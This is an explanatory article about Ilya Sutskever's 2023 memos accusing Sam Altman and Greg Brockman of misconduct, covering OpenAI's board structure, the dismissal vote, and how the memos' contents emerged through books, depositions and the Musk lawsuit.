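# Ilya Sutskever's 2023 Memos to the OpenAI Board About Sam Altman and Greg Brockman

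## OpenAI's board and the people in the dispute

In the autumn of 2023 Ilya Sutskever, chief scientist of the artificial intelligence company OpenAI and a member of its board, wrote two memos, one about the chief executive, Sam Altman, and one about the president, Greg Brockman, arguing that both were unfit to run the company. In the 52-page Altman memo, Sutskever used screenshots of messages as evidence and accused Altman on the first page of "a consistent pattern of lying". He secretly sent both memos to the three directors who did not work for OpenAI: Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. On 17 November 2023 Sutskever and these three directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman from the board. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and within five days Altman was chief executive again. A law firm later examined the dismissal, and lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath in a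 lawsuit that Elon Musk, another of OpenAI's founders, had brought against the company. In April 2026 The New Yorker reported on about seventy pages of the material.

### A nonprofit in control of a company

OpenAI was one of the world's most valuable start-ups, but its structure let four board members remove its chief executive without asking investors. Its founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. By 2019 it needed far more money for computing than donors would give, so it created a subsidiary that could take investment. OpenAI (2019) called this a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn returns up to a cap, which for first-round investors was 100 times their investment, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit.

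The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. Every investor and employee signed an agreement accepting that the company's obligation to the OpenAI Charter, its statement of principles, came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". This warning appeared in a large purple box at the top of the paperwork. The 2019 announcement, credited to Brockman and Sutskever, who were both later involved in the dispute, explained to the public why the board's authority should come before financial returns.

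Directors of an ordinary company owe a fiduciary duty (a legal obligation to act in another's interest) to the company and its shareholders. OpenAI instead declared in its Charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." This was a statement of principle that a court could not easily enforce. The purpose written into the nonprofit's articles of incorporation had a firmer legal basis. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, written to oppose OpenAI's later restructuring, argues that the founders chose the nonprofit form to create an enforceable duty to put the public ahead of investors. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), an investment contract that governed one of the companies in the structure, warned that the company might never make a profit and had no obligation to try.

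Microsoft, by far the largest backer, accepted these terms. It invested $1 billion at first and more than $13 billion by 2024, according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders*, but got no seat on the nonprofit's board.

In November 2023, a simple majority of the board could dismiss the chief executive, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026), a trade newsletter's account of documents from the trial of Musk's lawsuit. The newsletter drew on the analysis of David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified as Musk's expert. Since OpenAI restructured in October 2025, removing the chief executive has required the votes of two thirds of the for-profit company's directors who are not employees. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints those directors and can replace them, according to OpenAI's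 *Our structure*. Of the six people on the board in November 2023, only Altman and D'Angelo sit on it today.

OpenAI's directors had a kind of power that few companies have ever given a board. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) calls people in this position "self-appointed mission guardians" because nobody outside the group elects them and they decide how much profit to give up for the mission. Fried and Reiter count one earlier case, the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's under Unilever's ownership, and judge that it ended in failure. OpenAI's directors had full legal authority but no owners backing them, and they controlled very little of what the company ran on. Fortune (2023) observed three days after Altman's dismissal that Microsoft could withhold the computing power OpenAI's technology needed, whatever the bylaws provided. The staff could also leave,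 and both kinds of leverage mattered within days.

### Six directors and four votes

In November 2023 the board had six members. Altman, Sutskever and Brockman, who also chaired the board, were OpenAI executives. The other three worked elsewhere. D'Angelo ran Quora, a question-and-answer website. McCauley was a technology entrepreneur who also held an adjunct post at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute. Toner was director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos* called six "an unusually small number" for a company reportedly worth $80 billion.

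The board had been larger at the start of the year. Lichtenberg and Ivanova (2023), in *Silicon Valley leaders are calling Sam Altman's firing the biggest tech scandal*, list three directors who stepped down during 2023: Reid Hoffman, co-founder of LinkedIn; Shivon Zilis, a director at Musk's company Neuralink; and Will Hurd, a former Texas congressman. With them, the board had nine members. The 2021 tax filing, reproduced in Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, has ten names because it covers everyone who served at any point that year. It includes both Toner and Holden Karnofsky, whose seat she appears to have taken over.

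When the board had nine directors, a majority was five. Sutskever and the three independent directors had four votes, so they would have needed Hoffman, Zilis or Hurd to join them. A majority was still five after the first departure left eight directors. It fell to four when the second departure left seven, so the group no longer needed another vote, and it stayed at four when the third left six.

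| Directors in office | Votes needed to dismiss | Sutskever plus the three independent directors |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | one short |
| 8 | 5 | one short |
| 7 | 4 | enough |
| 6 | 4 | enough |

The three independent directors made up only half the board, and Altman and Brockman were unlikely to vote against themselves, so a majority required all three independent directors and Sutskever. If one of those four had changed their mind, the vote would have been tied. Sutskever later testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had been waiting for a board that made it feasible.

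Lichtenberg and Ivanova noted that Altman, unusually for a founder, held no equity in OpenAI, so he lacked the kind of control that Mark Zuckerberg has at Meta. In any case, the 2019 rules allowed only a minority of directors to hold financial stakes and barred those who did from voting where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Sutskever, unlike Altman, held a stake.

"Independent" here means only that a director was not on OpenAI's payroll. OpenAI's lawyers later asked about Toner's connections. She seems to have inherited her seat from Karnofsky, who had led Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation she had also been associated with. He is married to Daniela Amodei, who left OpenAI with her brother Dario and co-founded a competitor, Anthropic. Loeber plausibly infers from the Open Philanthropy link that Karnofsky chose Toner as his successor. These connections explain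 why some people inside OpenAI distrusted her motives, but they don't show that she acted for a rival.

The four were not a close group either. Sutskever said he had dealt with Toner "not too frequently" in 2023 before they first discussed Altman's management, and he said much the same about McCauley. He saw McCauley at OpenAI's offices about as often as there were board meetings. Directors who were there so rarely depended on the executives to tell them what was going on. The board's main power was to replace the chief executive, and much of what it knew about Altman came from Altman himself. This dependence is a large part of why an accusation of lying carried such weight with these directors.

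### Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and Murati

Altman, 38, had been OpenAI's chief executive since 2019 and was the public face of the AI boom that followed the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. He had previously been president of Y Combinator, a firm that funds and coaches start-ups. Lichtenberg and Ivanova attributed his reputation to his skill at raising large sums and his taste for ambitious bets rather than engineering.

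Brockman, the engineer of the pair, had been an early employee of the payments company Stripe (the third, according to The Information) and became its chief technology officer before helping to found OpenAI. The Altman memo mentions how Brockman left Stripe and how Altman left Y Combinator.

Sutskever was a scientist who earned his doctorate at the University of Toronto under Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. He was one of the creators of AlexNet, the image-recognition system whose success in 2012 persuaded much of the field to take up deep learning. He came to OpenAI from Google. By 2023 he and Jan Leike were leading OpenAI's Superalignment team, which was trying to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI (2023) set the team a four-year deadline and planned to give it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by that June.

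The three men had founded the company together and had known each other for eight years. Sutskever and Brockman were also friends, and Sutskever had officiated at Brockman's wedding in 2019, four years before writing the memo against him.

Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was not a director and had no vote. She worked directly with Altman and Brockman, and Sutskever testified that most, and perhaps all, of the screenshots in the Altman memo came from her. When the board dismissed Altman, it made her interim chief executive, as Fortune (2023) reported the next day. Supplying evidence against Altman and then replacing him does not establish that she wanted his job, and by the end of the weekend she was trying to bring him back.

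### AGI and the Deployment Safety Board

The directors had to protect a mission concerning artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. The Charter defines AGI in more economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, dates this wording to 2018 and notes that definitions vary between sources. The differences mattered in practice at OpenAI because, as TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* explains, the board could decide when the company had reached AGI. Microsoft's licence covered only technology short of that point.

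The people in this dispute expected to build AGI. In the 2019 announcement, OpenAI predicted that success would create orders of magnitude more value than it would ever owe its investors and staff. It also listed the risks: machines pursuing goals that their operators had specified badly, malicious people taking over systems already in use, and an economy growing out of control without making human lives better. The founders claimed not to mind who built AGI first. The open letter quotes Brockman as saying, "Our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". In the Charter, OpenAI even promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI before it did, and to help that project instead.

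If one believes all this, an untruthful chief executive in charge of AGI would be a problem for everybody, not just for shareholders, as at an ordinary software firm. According to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026), people close to Altman privately doubted him both as head of a company and as a leader of the technology. By the time he testified in October 2025, Sutskever expected little of whoever ends up in charge of AGI. He thought such a person would most likely be very good at handling power, and that the choice would be "like choosing between different politicians". He thought it would be very hard, though not impossible, for a saint to get the position.

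The Deployment Safety Board (DSB), a joint body of OpenAI and Microsoft, reviewed models before release and was separate from OpenAI's board of directors. The two companies established its procedures in 2021, before any law required them, and Microsoft described them in a paper for the British government's AI summit of autumn 2023. The companies agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that crossed one had to be reviewed before its first release or its later use in products. Staff prepared a file for the DSB recording which risks they had looked for, how they had measured them and what they had done about them. The file included the results of adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

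Neither company was supposed to deploy a model above the threshold without the panel's approval, according to OpenAI's paper for the same summit. The panel ruled only on releases, not on whether to train a model. It was also fairly new to the work. By OpenAI's account, the first model that qualified for review was GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, while Microsoft spoke of "several frontier models, including GPT-4".

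With a system of thresholds, somebody has to judge whether each new model has crossed one. This is easy for a model as far ahead of its predecessor as GPT-4 was, but harder for a revised version of a model the DSB has already approved. GPT-4 Turbo was such a version, and one of the accusations in the Altman memo concerns what Altman told Murati about whether it needed the DSB's approval.

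## How the contents of the memos became known

When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, it told the public that he had not been "consistently candid" and gave no examples. The examples were in Sutskever's memos, which very few people had seen. Outsiders learned about the memos slowly, through two books in 2025, Sutskever's sworn testimony that autumn, The New Yorker's article of April 2026 and the trial of Musk's lawsuit a few weeks later. These accounts vary widely in how directly they draw on the memos.

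### Two books in 2025

On 28 March 2025 The Wall Street Journal published an excerpt from a forthcoming book about Altman by one of its reporters, Keach Hagey, who had interviewed dozens of insiders. According to Al-Sibai, in *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI*, Hagey reported that the independent directors had received large PDF files of evidence by self-destructing Gmail messages. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #12*, highlighted Hagey's report that Sutskever had collected dozens of examples of alleged lies and other bad behaviour, and that most of the supporting screenshots came from Murati's account on Slack, the messaging service OpenAI's staff used. The blogger is not neutral, having argued since 2023 that Altman deserved to lose his job.

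Hagey also described the accusation about GPT-4 Turbo's safety review. So a year before The New Yorker's article, Journal readers could know who had compiled the evidence, roughly what form it took, how it reached the directors and what one of the accusations was, though they did not have Sutskever's own confirmation of any of it.

Sutskever's testimony is a useful check on Hagey's article, because he had not spoken to her and did not know the article when Musk's lawyer showed it to him in October 2025. He confirmed her statement that he had been waiting for a board that might replace Altman, but not her statement that he had expected OpenAI's employees to cheer the dismissal. He testified that he had expected them not to "feel strongly either way". Al-Sibai's retelling also needs correcting, because it describes Murati sending files to the directors alongside Sutskever. He testified that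 he had sent the memos himself, using material from her.

The Atlantic ran an excerpt from a second book, Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, in May 2025. Hao and Hagey both published before any court had made Sutskever testify about the memos.

### Sutskever's deposition

Musk's lawsuit accused OpenAI of betraying the nonprofit mission he had given it money to pursue. In July 2025 a federal magistrate judge, who handles disputes over evidence before a trial, ordered OpenAI to give Musk its documents about Altman's dismissal. Eslinger (2025) reported in *OpenAI Must Give Musk Info On Altman Firing In Fraud Suit* that the magistrate found them relevant to Musk's claims of fraud and breach of charitable trust. In the autumn, Sutskever's lawyer kept objecting that questions about the dismissal were a waste of time, and OpenAI's lawyer kept replying that the magistrate had already settled the point.

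Sutskever gave his deposition, a session of sworn questioning before trial, in San Francisco on 1 October 2025. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, showed him the Altman memo as Exhibit 19. Sutskever confirmed that he had written it, that he had sent it to the independent directors and that its opening accusation was his view at the time. Journalists had described the memo before, but this was the first time Sutskever had acknowledged it under oath.

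Molo read out the accusation on the first page. OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, later went through the memo page by page, reading out headings and sentences and asking Sutskever for the source of each piece of information. She wanted to show how much of it had come from Murati alone, but she also put much of the memo's wording on the record. Anyone quoting from the transcript over the following months therefore depended on what the two lawyers had chosen to read, which was passages that hurt Altman in Molo's case and passages with weak sourcing in Eddy's.

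Part of the transcript was public by 2 November, when Sun (2025) described it in *Ilya’s 10-Hour Deposition in Musk v. OpenAI Lawsuit Reveals Explosive New Details*. Sun says the memo accused Altman of a "persistent pattern of lying", but Sutskever wrote "consistent". Sun also says the deposition lasted nearly ten hours, while Sutskever's lawyer said during it that she would allow no more than seven. Breaks may account for the difference.

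### The court fight over the Brockman memo

During the same deposition, Molo asked whether a copy of the Brockman memo existed anywhere. Sutskever answered that "various lawyers" had one, including his own. His lawyer, Simona Agnolucci, then told him not to say anything he had learned from his lawyers about who else might have it.

At the end of the day's testimony, Molo said his side had only just learned that the document still existed, and he refused to treat the deposition as finished. Agnolucci called that false. She argued that press reports and one of Molo's own exhibits referred to the memo, and that Musk's lawyers had never asked for it during long negotiations over what Sutskever would hand over. Molo said he would take the matter to the court.

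Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson sided with Musk in mid-October. He wrote that the argument over who had asked for what did not matter, because the public knew only that the memo had been "self-deleting". Musk's lawyers had no reason to think a copy survived until Sutskever told them so. Hixson therefore excused them for not asking sooner because of the detail about vanishing emails, which Hagey had reported in March. He also found the memo relevant and ordered Sutskever to sit for a second deposition about his financial stake in OpenAI. The news service MLex summarized the order in *OpenAI co-founder must turn over secretive 'Brockman memo,' US judge says* (2025), but wrongly described the document as a memo by Brockman, when Sutskever wrote it about him.

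Sutskever did not comply at once. According to CTech's *Ilya Sutskever pushes back against Musk in OpenAI lawsuit*, he called the order "clearly erroneous" and an invasion of his constitutional right to financial privacy. He offered to let Musk's lawyers review the memo under strict confidentiality and to answer a narrow set of questions on video. Musk's lawyers asked the court to begin contempt proceedings, which can lead to punishment for defying an order. *OpenAI Co-Founder Dodges Musk Contempt Bid, For Now* (Koenig, 2025) reported that Hixson refused on 29 October. His earlier order had set no firm deadline, so he gave Sutskever until 5 November to produce the memo and finish his testimony, unless the district court granted a delay.

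Two days later the trial judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, upheld Hixson's order. She agreed with his reasoning and found nothing unlawful in it, according to MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must produce 'Brockman memo,' in US discovery win for Musk* (2025). She described the memo as one that "the OpenAI board reviewed" before dismissing Altman, though Sutskever had sent it only to the independent directors.

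The rulings gave the Brockman memo to Musk's lawyers but not to the public. Evidence that one side hands over before a trial can stay confidential, and this case had a protective order, a court order limiting who may see sensitive material. Molo complained during the October session that Sutskever's side had marked it "highly confidential from the outset".

More evidence became public in January 2026, when the court unsealed thousands of pages, including parts of the depositions of Altman, Sutskever, Brockman, Murati, Toner, McCauley and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Heath (2026) reviewed the documents before the trial in *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. According to the documents, Sutskever held about $4 billion in vested OpenAI shares when the board dismissed Altman, a figure that Agnolucci had told him not to give in October. That stake gave him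 a strong financial reason not to damage the company, so it is hard to believe that he wrote the memos purely for money, though he may have had personal motives.

### What The New Yorker added

The New Yorker published "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?" on 6 April 2026. *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026) gives its length as 16,000 words. The article's two reporters, Farrow and Marantz, had reviewed the memos, which distinguished it from the books and from coverage of the deposition. They reported that the full set was about seventy pages long and included photographs taken with a cellphone. The Altman memo takes up 52 of those pages, which would leave roughly eighteen for the Brockman memo and the human-resources documents.

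The two had worked on the story for more than a year and interviewed over a hundred people close to Altman. They discussed their method with the magazine's editor, David Remnick, on its radio programme, in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*. Remnick was a friendly questioner, though he told listeners that the magazine's owner, Condé Nast, has a commercial deal with OpenAI. Farrow said they had also spent months on lurid rumours about Altman's private life, which rivals were pushing hard, and had found no evidence for them. They printed that finding, which favoured Altman on the most damaging subject they looked into, and this is some reason to trust the rest of their reporting.

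Tech Brew noted that the article also drew on more than 200 pages of notes that Dario Amodei kept while he worked on safety at OpenAI. Semafor described Sutskever's and Amodei's papers together as memos by OpenAI staff, but Amodei's notes were his own record and were not part of what Sutskever sent the directors. Amodei wrote that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself", so a second senior colleague had reached a similar view. He now runs Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, which is a reason to give his judgement of Altman less weight.

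On the radio programme, Farrow spoke of "the famous memos that have never been made public". The documents themselves had not been published, but by April 2026 anyone could read some of their contents in the deposition transcript. It included the Altman memo's opening accusation, several of its section headings, and its claims about how Altman left Y Combinator and Brockman left Stripe. It also included Sutskever's admission that he had checked almost none of this with the people involved.

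The New Yorker showed how the opening accusation looks on the page. According to Tech Brew, the memo begins with a list under the heading "Sam exhibits a consistent pattern of . . .", and the first item is "Lying". Molo read this aloud in the deposition as one continuous sentence. The meaning is the same, but the layout suggests that Sutskever wrote the memo as a catalogue for readers who already knew the subject.

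More importantly, the article ended more than two years of speculation in Silicon Valley about what Sutskever had seen. Marantz said there was "not one smoking gun", although many people had supposed that the memos contained one shocking discovery, perhaps a dangerous breakthrough in the technology. He and Farrow, who had read the memos, found an accumulation of smaller episodes that convinced Sutskever Altman should not have his "finger on the button". Toner, a director who had acted on the memos, gave a similar account of the board's reasons at the trial the next month, describing "a pattern of behavior" and "no one single cause", according to Fortune (2026). The case against Altman therefore depends on how many of the smaller episodes hold up.

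### How Altman and OpenAI responded

Altman cooperated with the article. Remnick counted six conversations with him, and Farrow put the number at more than a dozen, including the final fact-checking. Altman did not deny that so many colleagues distrusted him. According to Farrow, Altman described a deep-rooted tendency to please people, admitted that it had caused problems and said he had changed over time. Farrow thought this was more sincere than Altman's earlier answers but also found him "somewhat resistant to self-reflection".

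Altman conceded less about particular episodes. Tech Brew reported that he maintains Y Combinator never fired him, which contradicts a claim in the Altman memo. Former colleagues recalled that he had posed as a champion table-tennis player but turned out to be one of the worst in the office. He replied that he had probably been joking. When the reporters asked about safety, he said that his "vibes don't match a lot of the traditional AI-safety stuff" and that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

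The article reported that OpenAI's leaders had once considered a plan to have world powers, including China and Russia, bid against one another for AGI, and that some staff had threatened to resign over it. OpenAI replied that this was one of many ideas it had considered for a time. When the reporters asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, which aims to prevent AI from destroying humanity, an OpenAI representative said, "That's not, like, a thing." Semafor reported that the company also published policy proposals on AI and jobs the day the article appeared.

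These answers address Altman's character and OpenAI's commitment to safety, but they do not rebut the memos episode by episode. Eddy's questions in the October deposition are more useful for that, because she challenged the sourcing of individual accusations.

### Whether the full texts are public

It is uncertain whether either memo was publicly available in full by December 2026. Farrow's remark on the radio implies that neither was before his article came out. The articles by Hagey and by Farrow and Marantz described and quoted from the material without reprinting all of it, and marking a document as a deposition exhibit does not make it public.

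The trial was the next opportunity for the memos to become public. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) kept a running list of exhibits as the court released them. The first exhibits listed, from 29 and 30 April, cover OpenAI's founding and the disputes in 2017 and 2018 over who would control it. Neither memo is among them. In one of these exhibits, from September 2017, Brockman and Sutskever jointly told Altman that they had not "been able to fully trust your judgements throughout this process", and asked why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. Sutskever therefore had doubts about Altman at least six years before he wrote the memos, and Brockman shared those doubts in 2017.

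On 11 May Sutskever told the jury that he had written the Altman memo. Reuters and Fortune both reported that he confirmed its "consistent pattern of lying" line. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) goes further than his October deposition, in which he testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, not that he had been collecting evidence for that long. The court may have released the memo around the time of his jury testimony, but this is unconfirmed.

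The Brockman memo is harder for outsiders to judge than the Altman memo. Molo did not have it in October and could not read from it, so that day's questioning produced no comparable series of quotations.

| Source | Date | Access to the memos | What it revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hagey, The Wall Street Journal | March 2025 | Interviews with insiders; direct access unclear | PDFs sent by self-deleting email; screenshots largely from Murati |
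| Hao, The Atlantic | May 2025 | Unclear | A second book's account of the dismissal |
| Sutskever's deposition | October 2025; partly public by 2 November | Author questioned with the Altman memo in front of him | Authorship, extracts from the text, weak checking; a surviving copy of the Brockman memo |
| Unsealed court evidence | January 2026 | Partial depositions of the people involved | Sutskever's $4 billion in shares |
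| Farrow and Marantz, The New Yorker | April 2026 | Reporters reviewed the memos | About seventy pages in all; cellphone photographs; no single decisive episode |
| Trial of Musk's lawsuit | April–May 2026 | Author testified; release of the full texts unconfirmed | Authorship confirmed before a jury; signs of distrust from 2017 |

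## How Sutskever compiled the memos and sent them

Most of what outsiders know about how Sutskever compiled the memos comes from his own deposition. Testifying two years later, he could not remember when the directors asked him for evidence or exactly how they worded the request, but the order of events is fairly clear.

### From conversation to memo

In recorded testimony that the jury watched in May 2026, Toner said the process began when Sutskever contacted her to talk and voiced serious concerns about Altman (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle over OpenAI*). Sutskever went on to discuss Altman with all three independent directors. He told them what he would later write on the memo's first page, and it worried them.

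No one asked Sutskever for anything in writing until after these discussions. He thought the request "most likely" came from D'Angelo, but allowed that the three might have made it together. As best he recalled, D'Angelo asked "if I have screenshots". Reuters reported from the trial that he prepared the document at the request of OpenAI's board, which is slightly imprecise, since these three were half the board and were keeping the discussions from Altman.

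So the directors had heard Sutskever's conclusion before they saw his evidence. They asked whether he could back up what he had told them, rather than asking him to find out whether Altman was honest. He testified that he wanted the directors to know about Altman's conduct, and that he already thought the appropriate action was "termination". This makes his memo on Altman closer to an argument for firing Altman than to a neutral investigation. Nothing the lawyers read aloud from it suggests that Sutskever looked for material in Altman's favour.

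Sutskever got the screenshots from Murati and used them to build a picture from many small pieces of evidence. He wrote the text himself, grouping the episodes under headings and in several places suggesting people the directors might want to talk to. When asked whether he had been careful about what he included, he said he had been "pretty careful".

Sutskever thought he had probably shown the finished memo to Murati, who had supplied most of the material, but he did not definitely remember doing so. He showed it to nobody else at OpenAI before sending it, so nobody else there could have caught a mistake.

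Sutskever said almost nothing about how he put the Brockman memo together. Whether Murati was the main source for that one too is unknown.

### A year of thinking

The Reuters headline refers to a year of gathering proof, but later in the article Sutskever confirms only that he had been *thinking* about removing Altman for that long. Only the later passage matches his deposition. When Eddy, OpenAI's lawyer, asked him how long he had been planning to propose Altman's removal, he replied that "planning" was the wrong word because removal was not feasible for most of that time.

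Sutskever had nobody he could usefully have sent a 52-page case for firing Altman to until departures in 2023 left the board with a majority that was "not obviously friendly with Sam". The request for screenshots came later, after he had begun talking to the independent directors.

Sutskever's testimony about Toner also points to a late start. In October 2023 she published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as he remembered it, praised its competitor Anthropic. He found it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to do this. He discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and at one point supported the idea. Within weeks, he and Toner both voted to dismiss Altman. Unless he was hiding his intentions from Altman, he and Toner were still only loosely allied in October.

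Sutskever most likely had doubts for a year or more and compiled the memos in a much shorter part of 2023, probably weeks. Some of the evidence may well be older than the memos. He told the jury that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time", and she could have been saving messages during that time, which would partly explain the headline.

The timing of Sutskever's loss of confidence is less certain. The blogger thezvi, summarising Hagey's account in The Wall Street Journal, traces his search for a replacement to a quarrel over research. Altman had promised both Sutskever and Jakub Pachocki, another senior researcher, that they could direct the company's research, and the confusion wasted months of work. If that is right, Sutskever had first-hand knowledge of one of the episodes in his Altman memo, and a reason to resent it.

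### Fifty-two pages and about seventy

Sutskever confirmed under oath that the Altman memo was 52 pages long, and the page numbers stamped on the deposition exhibit are consistent with that. Eddy called page 529 "the second page in", so the memo starts at page 528 and, at 52 pages, would end at page 579. The last page she asked about was 570, which is within that range.

Farrow and Marantz reviewed a set of about seventy pages. The Altman memo takes up 52 of them, and the Brockman memo probably accounts for most of the remaining eighteen or so. This is an inference, because Sutskever did not give the Brockman memo's length in his October testimony. Human-resources documents could make up some of the remainder, but the Altman memo already included at least one document of that kind, Murati's written review of Altman (pages 565 and 566). The more of these documents the Altman memo contains,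 the more of the remaining pages the Brockman memo is likely to fill.

### Why he kept the memos secret

Sutskever said he used disappearing email because he worried the memos would leak. When pressed on what he thought would happen if they did, he said only that it was "a generalized concern".

Sutskever testified that if Altman had learned of the discussions, Altman "would just find a way to make them disappear". He said he left out the rest of the board because he had been having the discussions only with the independent directors.

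By Toner's account, the fear had some basis. Heath (2026), in *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams*, quotes her deposition on an attempt to remove D'Angelo from the board. In April 2023, Altman emailed the board to say that D'Angelo's conflict of interest had grown too large and that D'Angelo seemed to need to step down. D'Angelo's company had a product, Poe, that ran on language models from OpenAI and some of its competitors. Toner objected that the directors had recently agreed to draw the line at close involvement with a company training its own rival models, and that D'Angelo had not crossed it. Brockman then offered a different reason, that D'Angelo's being both a customer and a director was causing communication difficulties inside the company. Toner concluded that the two were "searching for an excuse" because D'Angelo had become a more active director.

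She helped to dismiss Altman and is hardly neutral, but whether the emails exist is a question of fact. If she describes them correctly, the man who most likely asked for the screenshots had kept his board seat against Altman's wishes about six months earlier. Someone preparing a complaint for such a board had reason to think that the directors reading it might not stay on the board for long.

The cellphone photographs probably served the same purpose. A company can often see what its staff export or copy on its own laptops and accounts, but not what they photograph from a screen with a private phone. Sutskever did not explain the photographs in his October testimony, so this too is an inference, but it fits with the rest of how he worked.

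Because of the secrecy, however, Altman never got the chance to say that a message was out of context or that a conversation had gone differently. The directors also found it hard to use the evidence openly. According to thezvi, they were counting on Murati's support and kept quiet about their reasons partly because so much of their information had come from her.

### What a screenshot can prove

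A genuine screenshot is good evidence that someone wrote certain words to someone else. It doesn't show what the two said before or after, or on the phone, and it doesn't prove that the words are true. How much a screenshot proves about Altman therefore depends a good deal on who wrote the messages in it.

Page 570 of the exhibit shows texts between Brockman and Altman. Assuming the image is authentic, the directors could read Altman's own words rather than rely on someone's memory of them. Sutskever at first could not remember how he got the texts, then said he thought they came from Murati. Eddy moved on without asking how Murati got a private exchange between two other people.

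The memo's account of Altman's departure from Y Combinator is one of its more weakly sourced claims. It records a conversation between Murati and Brad Lightcap, a senior OpenAI executive, which Sutskever heard about from Murati. At best, this establishes that Murati said Lightcap had made the claim. Readers of the memo could not tell whether Lightcap knew what had happened at Y Combinator or was repeating office talk.

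Eddy took Sutskever through the memo in this way, passage by passage. His answers give a rough map of where the evidence came from:

| Subject of the passage | Where Sutskever got it | Who could have confirmed or denied it |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's exit from Y Combinator | Murati, passing on Lightcap's words | Lightcap |
| Brockman's exit from Stripe | Murati | Brockman |
| The safety review of GPT-4 Turbo | Murati, with screenshots | Jason Kwon, a senior executive on the legal side |
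| Altman setting Daniela Amodei against Murati | Murati | Amodei |
| Altman's reaction to criticism from Murati | Murati, with screenshots | Diane Yoon, who attended their meetings |
| Altman's promises to Sutskever and Pachocki | Partly his own experience | Pachocki |

In the last row, Sutskever was himself a witness. He testified that Altman had told him and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. He knew firsthand what Altman had told him, but he relied on Pachocki for the other half. The memo was therefore not all hearsay, but five of these six passages rest on one person. The number of screenshots could make the case look more broadly supported than it was, since many messages from one colleague are still a single account unless they contain other people's own words.

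Murati also took a list of complaints about Altman's management directly to the independent directors, according to thezvi's summary of Hagey. Hearing from her directly let them judge her credibility for themselves, but agreement between her account and the memo did not give them a second source.

The directors had firsthand knowledge of other matters. Heath quotes a passage of McCauley's deposition in which a lawyer put six incidents to her and she agreed that each had played a part in the decision. She mentioned screenshots for only one of them, the GPT-4 Turbo episode. The directors had experienced several of the others themselves, such as not hearing about ChatGPT before its release. The memo's weak sourcing is therefore a serious problem for the memo but a smaller one for the board's case as a whole.

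### The people Sutskever did not ask

Sutskever did not speak to his OpenAI colleagues Lightcap, Kwon or Yoon, or ask Brockman about Stripe. When Eddy asked why he had not approached the people he named, Sutskever said, "It didn't occur to me." He had "fully believed" what Murati told him.

By his own account, Sutskever never thought of asking colleagues or the company's lawyers, so he did not weigh the risk of asking against the value of an answer. He did not claim that he was avoiding questions that might tip off Altman, though that would have been a reasonable defence. The caution that led him to send disappearing emails would also have been a natural reason to hesitate before calling the lawyers, but he did not cite it.

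In the memo, Sutskever suggested that the directors speak to Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, and he named Peter Welinder as a witness to another episode. He did not know whether anyone had followed up the first two suggestions, and he had not discussed doing so with the other directors. As far as he knew, nobody on the board had spoken to Welinder about these matters either. D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley may have made enquiries of their own, but Sutskever, who would supply the fourth vote, went into that vote without knowing whether anybody had checked his claims. He later said that the process had been rushed because the board was inexperienced.

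Some checks would have been easy. Sutskever testified that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB, or whether Altman had wanted it to, although at the time he had thought he knew. The DSB's records should have shown whether the model had gone through it, without anyone having to confront Altman. Toner had already caught a similar discrepancy. According to thezvi, Altman claimed the panel had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, and she found that it had approved only one.

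### Second-hand evidence, two years on

Eddy asked Sutskever whether he had since learned facts that changed his view of the GPT-4 Turbo episode. He said he had not, but that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". He thought second-hand knowledge could be very useful, but that it was "an invitation for further investigation".

Sutskever was criticizing his own method, not withdrawing the accusations or saying that Murati had misled him. He said, in effect, that he had treated her reports as conclusive when he should have investigated them. By that standard, the memo was a sound reason to investigate Altman but a much weaker reason to dismiss him without investigating first.

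Murati has since repeated her main complaints under oath. In recorded testimony that the court played on 6 May 2026, she said her concern was about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", as reported in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She said he had been "creating chaos" and had at times been deceptive with her and others. According to Robertson and colleagues, she also said that he undermined her in her job and set executives against each other, and that the problems continued after he came back.

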